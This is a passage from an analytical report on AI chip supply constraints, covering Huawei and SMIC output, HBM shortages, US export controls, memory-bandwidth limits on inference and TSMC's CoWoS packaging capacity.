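This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs. The 90% interval for the total is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, or 3% to 12% of Colossus 2. Horinger is probably not the largest site in China. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that another centre in Inner Mongolia, possibly used by ByteDance, has 123,000 H100-equivalents, or about 11% of Colossus 2.

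DeepSeek reportedly plans a data centre of about one gigawatt nearby, which could start partial operations in late 2027 or early 2028, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. It would order at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips for the site, according to Channel Insider's *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China AI Data Center* (2026). That is half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, but they would provide only about as much computing power as 80,000 H100s, the same as Horinger has today, and would use about a fifth of the new site's electrical power.

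The national totals show a similar gap. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that about 10% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in China, including the chips China makes itself, and 72% in the United States. The estimates count chips by location, and their users may be in other countries.

### What limits Chinese output

SMIC's logic output does not seem to be what limits Huawei's accelerator production. If SMIC had made every die for Huawei's 2026 production at the yields in the example, it would have needed about 104,000 wafers, or 8,700 a month. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* put SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Even with poor yields, Huawei's accelerators would take about 15% of SMIC's 2026 capacity. SMIC has other customers, including Huawei's phone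 division, but SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC's capacity would stop limiting Ascend production.

HBM is the tighter limit. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese memory makers can supply enough HBM for only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million Ascends. Another 750,000 use the slower memory, and the rest depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM. Counting only Chinese-made HBM for Huawei, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory in 2026 and gets 2.7 times as much compute from each gigabyte, a combined gap of almost 200 times. The 950PR is good evidence of the shortage, because Huawei would have had little reason to design a chip around slow memory if it could have bought enough HBM.

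In the same model, China's memory makers expand by 2028 and Nvidia's lead over Huawei in HBM falls to 11 times. But Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte of HBM rises to 9 times, so Huawei still produces about 1% as much compute. Huawei could pair more logic with each gigabyte, but that would take more wafers from SMIC and might make logic the limit. Smuggling in ten times Huawei's entire domestic HBM supply for 2028 would cost over $40 billion and raise its output to only about 11% of Nvidia's.

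The shortage of HBM may come from a shortage of machines. IFP, an American think tank, argues that Chinese companies cannot produce AI chips at scale because of export controls on chipmaking equipment. This fits the slow start of Chinese HBM, but SMIC has kept adding advanced capacity with DUV machines bought from ASML. For logic chips, the controls seem to have limited how advanced the node is much more than the number of wafers.

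Poor software reduces what Huawei's chips can do. Huawei's software, CANN, is much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA, and DeepSeek gave up training its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips even after Huawei sent engineers to help. Software can matter as much as hardware. In SemiAnalysis tests on one Nvidia system, changing only the inference software raised output per chip from 1,920 to 9,228 tokens a second. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training whenever they can get them. Software does not limit how many chips Huawei makes, so its software problems are a disadvantage on top of the gap in chip production.

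### Export controls since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, issued its first broad rule covering advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment on 7 October 2022. BIS revised the rule twice in 2023 and updated its technical limits in 2024, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2024). According to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, Washington first blocked the chips, then the tools for making them, and then the parts China would need to build its own tools.

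The export controls had uneven effects. Patel said in 2024 that the controls on chips worked fairly well, while China still provided about 48% of ASML's revenue. Huawei also got around the controls on manufacturing that year by buying about $500 million of 7 nm wafers from TSMC through another company, Sophgo. China's best accelerators were therefore made on an old node, but partly by TSMC, which had better yields than SMIC.

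In December 2024 the United States extended its export controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chinese firms had expected this and bought about 13 million stacks in the last months of the year. Epoch AI estimates that this supply will run out in 2026. Huawei's output of chips with HBM now depends on how fast Chinese memory makers expand.

Tighter rules then halted official exports to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened for the Chinese market. Huawei became the country's largest source of new compute by rated speed, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Nvidia later prepared to export the more powerful H200. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Because the H200 has the same rated speed as the H100, this would be more than three times Huawei's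 estimated output for the year. That one policy change could have such a large effect suggests that Chinese developers lack finished accelerators far more than power or buildings.

Chinese companies could still rent advanced chips abroad, but a rule that BIS put into force on 19 November 2026 restricts this. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre they know will provide significant compute to companies with headquarters in China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s, less than a hundredth the size of Horinger. The rule also requires licences for chips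 going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for some American companies, and tightens the checks that foundries must make on their customers.

Congress is considering going further with the MATCH Act, which would bar ASML from selling or servicing machines in China and put up to $9 billion of sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* reports that the bill targets the immersion DUV machines used for multipatterning, including those already in China, and gives allies 150 days to adopt similar rules. The Dutch government opposes it. Patel says all of China's 7 nm capacity uses ASML's DUV machines, so a ban on servicing could limit how many wafers China can make as well as which node it can reach, and might make logic the tightest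 constraint. Patel expects that by 2030 China will make its own DUV tools and have working EUV tools, though not many of them.

### Chinese models close to the frontier

Patel said in March 2026 that Chinese models had recently been as competitive as they had ever been, although the newest American models had widened the gap a little. China's ability to stay that close with a tenth of the world's AI compute could mean that older nodes are enough, but there are several other possible explanations.

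Foreign chips explain part of China's AI progress. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is about a third of the country's total, and legal imports are additional. Many of Huawei's 910Cs also contain TSMC dies and Korean HBM. Chinese customers' use of chips abroad through the cloud explains some more, but Epoch AI's smuggling figures exclude it and nobody has a good estimate of how much it contributes.

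A follower also needs less compute than a leader. By the estimate quoted earlier, the compute needed to match an existing model's capability falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. China's share of compute is a seventh of America's, and at that rate a lab with a seventh of the leader's compute could match the leader's results about six to eight months later. Observers describe roughly this lag, so Chinese progress is consistent with compute mattering. However, national shares are only a rough guide to how much compute any one lab has.

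Part of that advantage probably comes from distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of another company's stronger model. Patel expects this to become harder as American companies sell finished work and hide the reasoning behind it. If he is right, and American labs keep adding compute faster, Chinese models should fall further behind. If Chinese models keep pace without access to such answers, better algorithms would be the more likely explanation.

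None of this shows how well Chinese labs can train on Chinese chips. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* found only one notable lab, Zhipu AI, that mentions Huawei's Ascends in its training documents, although at least 40% of top models disclose nothing about their hardware. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators, and Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is plausible. Zhipu's training shows that 7 nm-class chips can train a serious model. It is weaker evidence that China could match the scale of the leading American labs, because the 910Cs that make up most of China's installed Huawei compute depended on foreign dies and memory that Huawei can no longer freely buy.

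## Memory as a limit

The HBM shortage that holds back Huawei also affects Nvidia and Google. Fewer memory stacks mean fewer finished accelerators, and an accelerator with slow memory uses only part of its logic dies' computing capacity. The second effect is easy to miss because chip companies advertise operations per second, which a chip reaches only if data always arrives in time.

### Operations per byte

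A large model's parameters, also called weights, take up far more space than the SRAM on a logic die provides, so they stay in HBM and the chip must read them in as it calculates. If they arrive more slowly than the arithmetic circuits can use them, the circuits idle.

Capacity is the amount of data a memory holds, and bandwidth is the amount it delivers per second. Capacity determines whether a model fits. Bandwidth matters more or less depending on how much arithmetic a program does with each byte it reads, a ratio that engineers call operational intensity. The speed a chip can reach is

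operations per second = min(peak operations per second, bandwidth × operations per byte).

On a graph, a chip's speed rises in a straight line as operations per byte increase, then goes flat at the chip's peak. Engineers call this roofline analysis, after the graph's shape. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* also uses it to check software, because a model that runs well below the roofline probably needs more programming work. Pretraining is mostly on the flat part, because the chip reads a weight once and then uses it for thousands of tokens. Text generation is on the sloped part, where the chip does few operations per byte.

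Chips have become harder to use fully because computing speed has grown faster than memory bandwidth. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*, an older study, found that computing speed doubled about every 2.3 years, memory capacity every 4 years, and bandwidth every 4.1. At those rates, a decade multiplies speed by about 20 and bandwidth by about 5.4, so a program needs nearly four times as many operations per byte to use the whole chip. The gap between speed and bandwidth, known as the memory wall, was still widening in 2026, when Rubin arrived with 3.5 times Blackwell's training speed and 2.4 times its bandwidth.

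### How fast one chip can write

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. For every token, the chip has to read all the weights that the model uses, which engineers call the active weights. For a single user, this sets a ceiling:

tokens per second ≤ bandwidth / size of the active weights.

Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, uses all of its 70 billion parameters for every token. At 8 bits each, they take up 70 GB. An H100 reads about 3 TB per second from memory, so it can generate at most 43 tokens a second. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, for a total of 140 billion operations. At its rated 2 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second, the H100 could do the arithmetic for 14,300 tokens a second. Because memory limits it to 43, its arithmetic circuits are busy about 0.3% of the time.

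| Accelerator | Rated operations per second | Memory bandwidth | Operations per byte needed for full speed | Most tokens per second, one user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 2 quadrillion (8-bit) | 3 TB/s | 670 | 43 |
| Nvidia B200 | 10 quadrillion (4-bit) | 8 TB/s | 1,250 | 114 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 35 quadrillion (4-bit) | 19.2 TB/s | 1,820 | 274 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 2 quadrillion (4-bit) | 4 TB/s | 500 | 57 |
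| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 2 quadrillion (4-bit) | 1.6 TB/s | 1,250 | 23 |

The Ascend 950DT can do arithmetic less than a seventeenth as fast as Rubin, but it can generate text about a fifth as fast. The two Ascend chips have the same logic dies, but the one with better memory can generate text two and a half times as fast as the other.

Spreading a model over more chips adds bandwidth but doesn't fix the mismatch between memory speed and computing speed. *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference* gives the example of a 1.6 TB model running on 20 H100s. For each token, reading the weights takes about 27 milliseconds and the arithmetic about 0.05 milliseconds, so the chips are busy 0.2% of the time, before counting the time they spend exchanging data. *AI Hardware Memory Systems SRAM vs DRAM Inference Architecture*, a personal essay, finds a smaller gap for the H200,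 which has faster memory than the H100. It estimates that generating text takes about 1.6 operations per byte, while the H200 needs 90 times as many to run at full speed.

### Batching and caching

Providers avoid running a chip this way where they can by serving many users together in a batch. The chip reads each weight once and applies it to one token for every user, so a batch of 100 allows 100 times as much arithmetic per read. Each user still waits for the whole read, so the maximum speed per user stays the same. Companies with many customers can fill large batches more easily, which is why the essay with the 20 H100s concludes that memory limits favour large providers.

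Each conversation also adds its own data. To write the next token, the model uses every earlier token, and reprocessing them all would be wasteful. The chip therefore stores intermediate results for each token in what engineers call the KV cache (for keys and values). Llama 3.3 70B stores 2,048 numbers per token in each of its 80 layers, which comes to 328 KB per token at 16 bits per number. The chip reads a user's entire cache for every new token.

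The table applies this to a Rubin serving the 70 GB model.

| Users | Text per user | Data read per step | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, all users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 tokens | 70 GB | 273 | 273 |
| 100 | 1,000 tokens | 103 GB | 187 | 18,700 |
| 1 | 100,000 tokens | 103 GB | 187 | 187 |
| 6 | 100,000 tokens | 267 GB | 72 | 432 |

Batching works very well for short conversations and badly for long ones. Rubin's 288 GB can hold only six long conversations at once. Even with unlimited capacity, total output could not exceed about 590 tokens a second, because each long conversation adds 33 GB of data to read at every step. Without the cache, writing one token would take 14 quadrillion operations, and Rubin could write only two or three tokens a second at its full rated speed.

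Long conversations are now the norm. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that AI agents, which work through many steps and carry their history with them, dominate production inference. The paper's test for SemiAnalysis replays real coding sessions with up to a million tokens of context, in which more than 95% of the tokens in a request are already in the cache. If the provider has kept that cache, reading the request takes about a twentieth of the arithmetic. For Llama 3.3 70B, a million-token cache would take 328 GB, more than all the HBM on a Rubin, though newer models store much less per token. Providers move caches that do not fit in HBM to the server's ordinary memory or to solid-state drives, which are slower.

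Comparing Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 racks comes close to isolating the effect of memory bandwidth. Their chips have the same bandwidth, but the GB300's have 50% more memory and do 4-bit arithmetic 50% faster. In SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX*, with the open model GLM 5.3 writing 135 tokens per second for each user, the GB200 handled 14,234 tokens per second per chip and the GB300 16,586, or 17% more. A gain well below 50% is what one would expect if bandwidth were the main limit, although less mature software for the newer chip could have the same effect.

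### An index that includes memory and links

These mismatches make rated operations a poor measure of how much work a stock of chips can do. Bandwidth, capacity and links can all improve while the rated speed stays the same, so inference performance can improve much more than operations per second (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In November, *Inference Performance Index* (Li, 2026) introduced a new Epoch AI measure that compares chips on memory and communication between chips as well as on arithmetic.

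Li combined the index with chip sales to get the growth rates quoted earlier, 4.6-fold a year for agentic inference and 2.6-fold for 8-bit compute. Each unit of rated compute could therefore do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. On a logarithmic scale, 63% of the growth in agentic inference came from more compute and 37% from factors that a count of operations leaves out. The most likely such factors are larger memories and racks that link 72 chips, neither of which requires smaller transistors. The index suits agents, whose long caches use memory heavily, but a plain count of operations is probably more accurate for pretraining.

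Nvidia reports a larger gain from its own tests, which ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro on AA-AgentPerf, a benchmark that counts how many agents a system can serve at a given speed. Each chip in a GB300 rack served 57.5 agents at once, compared with 1.4 for an H200, a 41-fold gain. The gain per megawatt was 24-fold. Memory bandwidth per chip less than doubled from the H200 to the GB300, and rated operations rose about 7.5-fold, even when comparing 4-bit operations on the GB300 with 8-bit operations on the H200. Most of the remaining gain must come from the links between chips, the software and the choice of test, and Nvidia had an incentive to choose a favorable test.

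### Making HBM

HBM consists of stacked dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. Each DRAM cell holds one bit as an electric charge, and a fab prints billions of cells on each die. To make HBM, the manufacturer also etches thousands of holes through the silicon and fills them with copper, grinds the wafer until it is thinner than a human hair, and saws it into dies. It then stacks the dies on a base die, which manages the data moving to and from the accelerator, and bonds them so that the copper columns line up. A Rubin stack holds 36 GB, in twelve layers of 3 GB.

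Taller memory stacks are more likely to fail, and each failure wastes good dies along with the bad one. If each layer has a 99% chance of working after bonding, 92% of eight-layer stacks will work, compared with 89% of twelve-layer stacks. At 98% per layer, only 78% of twelve-layer stacks will work. Google's and Amazon's newest accelerators are also moving from eight layers to twelve, according to Chiam and colleagues.

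The second difficulty is speed. An HBM4 stack has 2,048 data connections to the accelerator, and its bandwidth is the speed of each connection multiplied by 2,048. Chiam and colleagues reported in March 2026 that Nvidia wanted about 11 gigabits per second on each connection, and that memory makers, especially Micron, struggled to reach this at acceptable yields. Eight stacks at that speed give 22.5 TB per second, close to the 22 TB that Nvidia announced for Rubin in January 2026. Rubin's final bandwidth of 19.2 TB per second works out to 9.4 gigabits per second on each connection, about 15% below the target, which suggests that too few stacks could reach 11 gigabits.

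HBM also uses a lot of silicon. The copper columns and the wide connection take up room on each die, and more dies end up in failed stacks. Chiam and colleagues estimate that HBM takes about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM, rising to nearly four times with HBM4 and higher still with its successor. At four times, the HBM on one Rubin takes as much wafer area as 1,150 GB of ordinary memory, enough for 72 laptops with 16 GB each. Each CPU in a Rubin rack also has 1,536 GB of ordinary memory, three times as much as in the previous generation, or 768 GB per accelerator. By this estimate, ordinary DRAM accounts for about 40% of the memory wafers that go into a Rubin rack.

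Demand for memory per accelerator is also rising quickly. Chiam and colleagues expect Rubin Ultra, a later version of the chip, to carry about four times as much HBM as Rubin. Memory makers cannot add wafers fast enough to keep up because, like TSMC, they are short of cleanroom space, and they have little reason to convert lines from ordinary DRAM. Even if sales of phones, PCs and other devices fell by half, it would help only partly. According to the same analysis, that would free 55 billion gigabits of ordinary DRAM, or 14% of total demand. Converting that capacity to HBM4, at four gigabits of DRAM to one of HBM4, would yield about 14 billion gigabits, or 40% of the HBM that AI needed in 2026.

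### How long the shortage may last

SK Hynix said in October 2026 that the memory shortage could last through 2030, and that it had signed long-term agreements for more than half of its production capacity in 2027 and 2028 (Ganglani 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). The company benefits if customers expect a long shortage, because they negotiate earlier. But its third-quarter results also point to a shortage, with an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won ($62 billion) on revenue of 104.6 trillion, a margin of 80%.

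SK Hynix's "more than half" can be consistent with reports that memory makers have nothing left to sell. Han (2026), in *2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply*, wrote in August that makers had completed much of their negotiation over 2027 capacity. A long-term agreement covers several years, but a maker can allocate the rest of its output a year at a time. Han also describes the whole industry, while SK Hynix's figures cover only that company. The further claim that everything is sold out through 2029 goes beyond those figures, which leave up to half of 2028 outside long-term agreements and do not cover 2029.

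High profits give memory makers a reason to build factories, but SK Hynix plans to spend less than half of one quarter's operating profit on capacity in 2026. The planned spending is at least 40 trillion won, up from about 30 trillion in 2025, while the company intends to return 100 trillion won to shareholders. Spending is limited partly by the time it takes to build cleanrooms and probably also by caution, because memory makers have often expanded in a boom and then sold at a loss. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) warns of future overcapacity even as demand for HBM causes shortages in other industries, and SK Hynix's shares had fallen by half from their mid-year peak on fears that AI spending would slow. If AI spending does slow, the shortage could end well before 2030 even if no new fabs are built.

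Some forecasts treat HBM as the limiting input. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimate how many accelerators the industry could build from projected HBM shipments between 2025 and 2027. They conclude that the compute produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's best models. This assumes that logic, packaging and power keep up, and the number would be smaller if any of them fell behind.

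### Ways round the memory limit

The most radical alternative to HBM is to keep the whole model in SRAM on the logic die, as the startups Groq and Cerebras did with their chips. The essay on SRAM and DRAM estimates that SRAM beside the arithmetic circuits has about 200 times the bandwidth of HBM, so reading the weights no longer limits the speed for a single user. Buyers seem willing to pay for that speed. Peake's *AI Chip Architectures* reports that OpenAI now runs some of its inference on Cerebras hardware and that Nvidia absorbed Groq in a $20 billion deal.

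The drawback is limited capacity. Cerebras makes a single chip of about 46,000 square millimetres from a whole wafer, and it holds 44 GB. *Not all "AI Chips" do the same thing* points out that Llama 3.3 70B takes 140 GB at 16 bits, so Cerebras has to bring in weights from outside the wafer or use several wafers, and either way loses some of the advantage. Groq's first chip held only 230 MB, so even the 8-bit version would need about 300 of them. The 1.6 TB model would take 37 Cerebras wafers for the weights alone. Six Rubins could hold it, and SemiAnalysis' figures imply that about one 3 nm wafer supplies six Rubins along with their CPUs and switches. The 37 wafers could serve users much faster, so with enough users to keep them busy, the difference in cost per token would be smaller than the difference in wafers.

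Newer nodes will not help much, because SRAM cells have almost stopped shrinking. TSMC's 2 nm process fits 38.1 megabits of SRAM into a square millimetre. At that density, replacing the HBM on one Rubin GPU would take about 60,000 square millimetres of SRAM, or 86% of a wafer. Using SRAM to avoid the memory shortage therefore requires much more manufacturing capacity at advanced nodes, which is also scarce.

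Using cheaper memory is a milder change, and it works for reading prompts, as on Huawei's 950PR. When a chip reads a user's prompt, it can process all the tokens together and use each weight many times. With 4-bit weights, each byte holds two weights and allows four operations per token, so a prompt of a little over 300 tokens is enough to reach the 1,250 operations per byte at which the 950PR's arithmetic units are fully used. A provider can thus read prompts on chips with slower memory and write answers on chips with HBM. This requires a second type of chip and moving the cache from one to the other. It also doesn't avoid the memory shortage entirely, because cheaper memory uses a third or a quarter as much wafer area per bit as HBM but comes from the same three companies' cleanrooms.

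Developers can also compress a model's weights and cache. Storing the weights in 4 bits instead of 8 halves the memory they need and doubles the limit that memory sets on how fast the model can generate text. But too much compression makes the model's answers worse, and developers can take the step from 8 bits to 4 only once.

Model designers have found larger savings. In a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token to one expert in 32, a chip serving a single user reads about 3% of the expert weights per token. All the experts must still fit in memory, and batching removes much of the saving because different users' tokens go to different experts. If the model chose experts at random, a batch of 32 tokens would use 64% of them and a batch of 100 would use 96%. The chip would also apply each expert it read to only some of the batch's tokens, whereas it applies an ordinary model's weights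 to all of them. Another method, speculative decoding, has a small model guess several tokens ahead and the large model check them all in one read of its weights. This uses spare arithmetic capacity to save scarce bandwidth, but wrong guesses waste work, and the small model also takes up memory.

All these methods get more use out of each gigabyte, and developers combine them. They also help explain why memory demand has kept rising, because cheaper long contexts encourage users to run longer tasks.

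### Whether memory belongs in the claim

HBM and advanced logic both need cleanrooms that take years to build, and a handful of companies make nearly all of each. Samsung and SK Hynix print some layers of their newest DRAM with EUV machines, so they compete with TSMC for ASML's output. One could therefore argue that a memory shortage supports the claim that AI progress depends on leading-edge manufacturing, because the limit is advanced chipmaking in general.

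That defence changes the claim, because the scarcity premise concerns logic dies from the newest nodes. If HBM is the binding constraint, another thousand 3 nm wafers will not produce more accelerators. Memory and logic dies are also made in different fabs. SK Hynix cannot make Rubin's compute dies in its DRAM fabs, and TSMC does not make DRAM, so a new TSMC plant in Arizona would not increase the supply of memory dies. The two kinds of fab share only some of their machines. Micron made its first HBM4 from DRAM dies printed without EUV, although it was also the maker furthest behind on speed.

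A memory shortage therefore counts against the narrow version of the claim, but it is consistent with the broader version, that AI depends on a few hard-to-build semiconductor factories. Amodei's description of chips as the greatest bottleneck already covers memory, so a memory shortage does not weaken it. The broader version is easier to defend but less useful for prediction, because it does not identify which factory's output will limit AI next year.

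The memory wall also makes leading-edge chip manufacturing less important for some kinds of AI work. A chip generating text for a few users, or for many users with long histories, gains almost nothing from more arithmetic transistors, and reinforcement learning consists largely of generating text. Pretraining and reading prompts still benefit from faster logic. But a company that replaced HBM with on-chip SRAM would depend on TSMC's wafers more than Nvidia does.

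## Packaging, links between chips and specialised parts

An accelerator cannot work until a packaging line has connected its logic dies to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and training a frontier model requires a network that links thousands of accelerators. Most of the parts that make these connections come from older chipmaking processes or from outside the chip industry. If one of them runs short, extra 3 nm wafers do not help, and leading-edge manufacturing is not the limiting factor until the shortage ends.

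### How CoWoS joins logic and memory

TSMC first makes the interposer by printing layers of copper wiring on a blank silicon wafer, using an old process because the wires are far wider than those in a logic die. It also etches holes into the silicon and fills them with copper. Machines then place the logic dies and HBM stacks face down on the wafer, on tens of thousands of solder bumps a few hundredths of a millimetre apart, and heat melts the bumps into joints. TSMC fills the gaps with resin, moulds a protective layer around the dies, and grinds away the back of the wafer until the copper-filled holes show, so that power and signals can pass through the interposer. These steps are the "chip-on-wafer" part of the name CoWoS.

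In the "on-substrate" step, a saw cuts the wafer into separate assemblies and a machine solders each one to its substrate. The package then gets a metal lid to carry heat away, and test machines check that it works.

The original version, CoWoS-S, uses a single piece of silicon as the interposer. According to 蘇 (2026), *台積CoWoS-L產能吃緊 Intel EMIB-T能否搶走AI封裝訂單？*, a Taiwanese report on research by TrendForce, it has room for two logic dies and eight HBM stacks, and physical limits make a much larger one difficult to build. The newer CoWoS-L replaces most of the silicon with cheaper wiring layers and embeds small silicon bridges where dies need to exchange data quickly. Nvidia and AMD already use CoWoS-L, while Microsoft's Maia 200 still uses CoWoS-S. TrendForce expects Amazon and Microsoft to move to CoWoS-L in 2027.

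A bad joint is expensive because nobody can take the package apart again. Once the resin has set, a single failed connection can condemn two good compute dies and eight good memory stacks. Logic and HBM together make up about three-quarters of component spending, so most of the accelerator's value goes into the bin. (Makers test the parts beforehand and build in some spare connections, which reduces the losses.)

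The share of packages that work falls with each part added. A package with two logic dies and eight memory stacks needs ten placements. If each placement succeeds 99.5% of the time, about 95% of packages work, and at 99% only about 90% do. Individual joints must be far more reliable, because a package with 100,000 joints can reach a 95% yield only if no more than about one joint in two million fails.

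At a 90% packaging yield, Nvidia needs about 111 sets of parts to make 100 good accelerators. That includes 888 HBM stacks, compared with 800 if no parts were lost. Packaging losses therefore make a memory shortage worse.

### Larger packages, fewer per wafer

Engineers measure interposers in reticles. One reticle is the largest area a lithography machine can print in a single exposure, 26 by 33 mm or 858 square millimetres. Wei told analysts in October 2026 that TSMC was mass-producing five-reticle packages and developing nine- and fourteen-reticle versions, according to the transcript in 张 (2026), *台积电法说会*.

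The table shows how many square interposers of each size fit on a 300 mm wafer with a 3 mm margin at the edge. The smallest size, 3.3 reticles, is about the limit of CoWoS-S.

| Interposer size | Area | Interposers per wafer | Share of the wafer used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 reticles | 2,830 mm² | 17 | 68% |
| 5 reticles | 4,290 mm² | 12 | 73% |
| 9 reticles | 7,720 mm² | 5 | 55% |
| 14 reticles | 12,010 mm² | 3 | 51% |

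Going from five reticles to fourteen makes the package 2.8 times as large but cuts the number that fit on a wafer by a factor of four, because larger squares leave more of the round wafer unused. A packaging line that handles the same number of wafers each month will therefore produce far fewer accelerators, though each will be more powerful.

TSMC's answer is CoPoS, which replaces the round wafer with a rectangular panel. A square panel 310 mm on a side has 36% more area than a wafer but would hold nine interposers of the nine-reticle size, while a wafer holds five. Wei presented CoPoS in October as a way to control future costs. *CoWoS與SoIC共構台積電先進封裝護城河 藉深度整合強化系統級封裝優勢* (2026), from the Taiwanese trade publication DIGITIMES, also treats it as the successor to CoWoS. Wei said in July that TSMC's trial line needed about another year before customers could use it in production.

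### Packaging capacity in late 2026

In March 2026 Chiam and colleagues described CoWoS as tight but easing, and 3 nm wafers as the bigger problem. But on TSMC's July call, Wei told an analyst that packaging capacity was so tight that "it limits my customers' growth". In September Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that both the leading-edge nodes and CoWoS were still in short supply. In late November DIGITIMES's *伺服器CPU轉向類CoWoS 日月光與矽品產能2027首超Amkor* (2026) reported that TSMC's CoWoS lines were full and that accelerators had priority, which pushed server CPU makers to other packaging firms.

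Wei's remark is good evidence that packaging was a binding constraint in mid-2026. He then welcomed a rival's packaging method because it would let customers package more of TSMC's wafers, which makes sense only if a lack of packaging was holding some of those wafers back. But he also had a reason to sound relaxed, since the analyst had asked whether that rival threatened TSMC. Wei said in the same answer that wafers make up most of TSMC's business.

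On the same call, Wei said the gap between demand and supply at 3 nm and below was very big, but he would not put a number on it. The wafer and packaging shortages are probably similar in size, and which one a company feels first may depend on how much of each it has booked. TSMC plans its CoWoS lines around the wafers it expects to make, so packaging can become the limit for a while whenever its fabs produce more wafers than planned.

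The industry will need much more packaging in 2027. DIGITIMES's *2027年高階運算晶片封裝由台積電主導 日月光、艾克爾產能將擴增* (2026) forecasts shipments of 26 million high-end accelerators for cloud data centres, with TSMC packaging 85.8% of them, or 22.3 million. Assuming no failures, TSMC would need about 109,000 wafers a month if all of those had 3.3-reticle interposers, and about 155,000 if all had five-reticle ones. Its capacity at the end of 2025 was about 66,000, so even the lower figure would require growth of 65% in little more than a year, which is about the pace TSMC achieved during 2025.

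Packaging can expand this quickly because it is cheap compared with making logic. TSMC planned to spend $60 billion to $64 billion on new capacity in 2026, with 70% to 80% going to advanced nodes and only 10% to 20% to packaging, testing, mask making and other things. That smaller share is at most $13 billion, about a quarter of the cost of a one-gigawatt Rubin data centre. Packaging lines also need no EUV machines, but they can still face unusual shortages. Wei said that some customers' chips now need so much testing that test machines are scarce, and that TSMC moves money between fabs and packaging depending on which tools are short.

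### Intel's EMIB-T and the outside packagers

Intel's method, EMIB, replaces the interposer with small silicon bridges embedded in the substrate under the edges where two dies meet. Intel solders the dies directly to the substrate. This saves the cost of a large interposer and avoids the problem of fitting large squares onto round wafers. However, all the other wiring has to run through the substrate, which cannot hold wires as fine as an interposer can, and that limits performance. An ordinary bridge also obstructs power and signals coming up from below. The newer version, EMIB-T, has copper-filled holes that carry them straight through the bridge.

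Intel has started making the first batches of an EMIB-T package about 120 mm square, and its engineers have validated HBM from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron for packages of this class, according to *Intel’s 120 mm AI package makes room for memory from three suppliers* (GeekRadar, 2026). Intel rates the package at nine reticles, but the whole package covers 14,400 square millimetres, or almost seventeen reticles, so the nine must refer to a smaller area inside it. *Intel EMIB-T Breaks Past Existing AI & HPC Scaling Limits* (Mujtaba, 2026) describes a demonstration at a packaging conference of designs larger than ten reticles, with memory running at 12 gigabits per second or more on each connection. Rubin's memory runs at 9.4 gigabits per second on each connection.

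These figures put Intel ahead of the five-reticle packages that TSMC was making in October, but first batches and demonstrations are weak evidence of yield. Wei said in October that he thought no other company could mass-produce five-reticle packages, and that TSMC's yields were very good. TrendForce, which sells neither company's packaging, expects CoWoS-L to remain the mainstream choice until 2028 because it is more mature and has better yields.

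Outside customers have also been slow to adopt Intel's advanced packaging. Intel began using the technology in its own products between 2017 and 2019 (Shilov, 2026, *Analyzing Intel's EMIB and Foveros advanced packaging roadmaps*). Microsoft became the first outside company to commit publicly to EMIB in November 2026, most of a decade later (Shilov, 2026, *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer*). The deal is part of a wider agreement that also covers Intel's Xeon processors (Intel, 2026). TrendForce reports that Google may adopt EMIB-T in 2027 and that Amazon is testing EMIB. A shortage at TSMC should shorten the wait for the next public orders.

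The other option is to hire a firm that specialises in packaging and testing. The largest are ASE of Taiwan, which owns SPIL, and Amkor of the United States. They offer methods similar to CoWoS, and DIGITIMES expects the combined capacity of ASE and SPIL for this work to pass Amkor's for the first time in 2027. Nvidia turned to Amkor to package H200s for China when it expected export licences. Moving simpler products such as server CPUs to these firms leaves more of TSMC's lines for the large accelerators that are hardest to make elsewhere. The forecast for 2027 is that firms other than TSMC will package about 3.7 million accelerators, or one in seven.

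### Why one model needs thousands of chips

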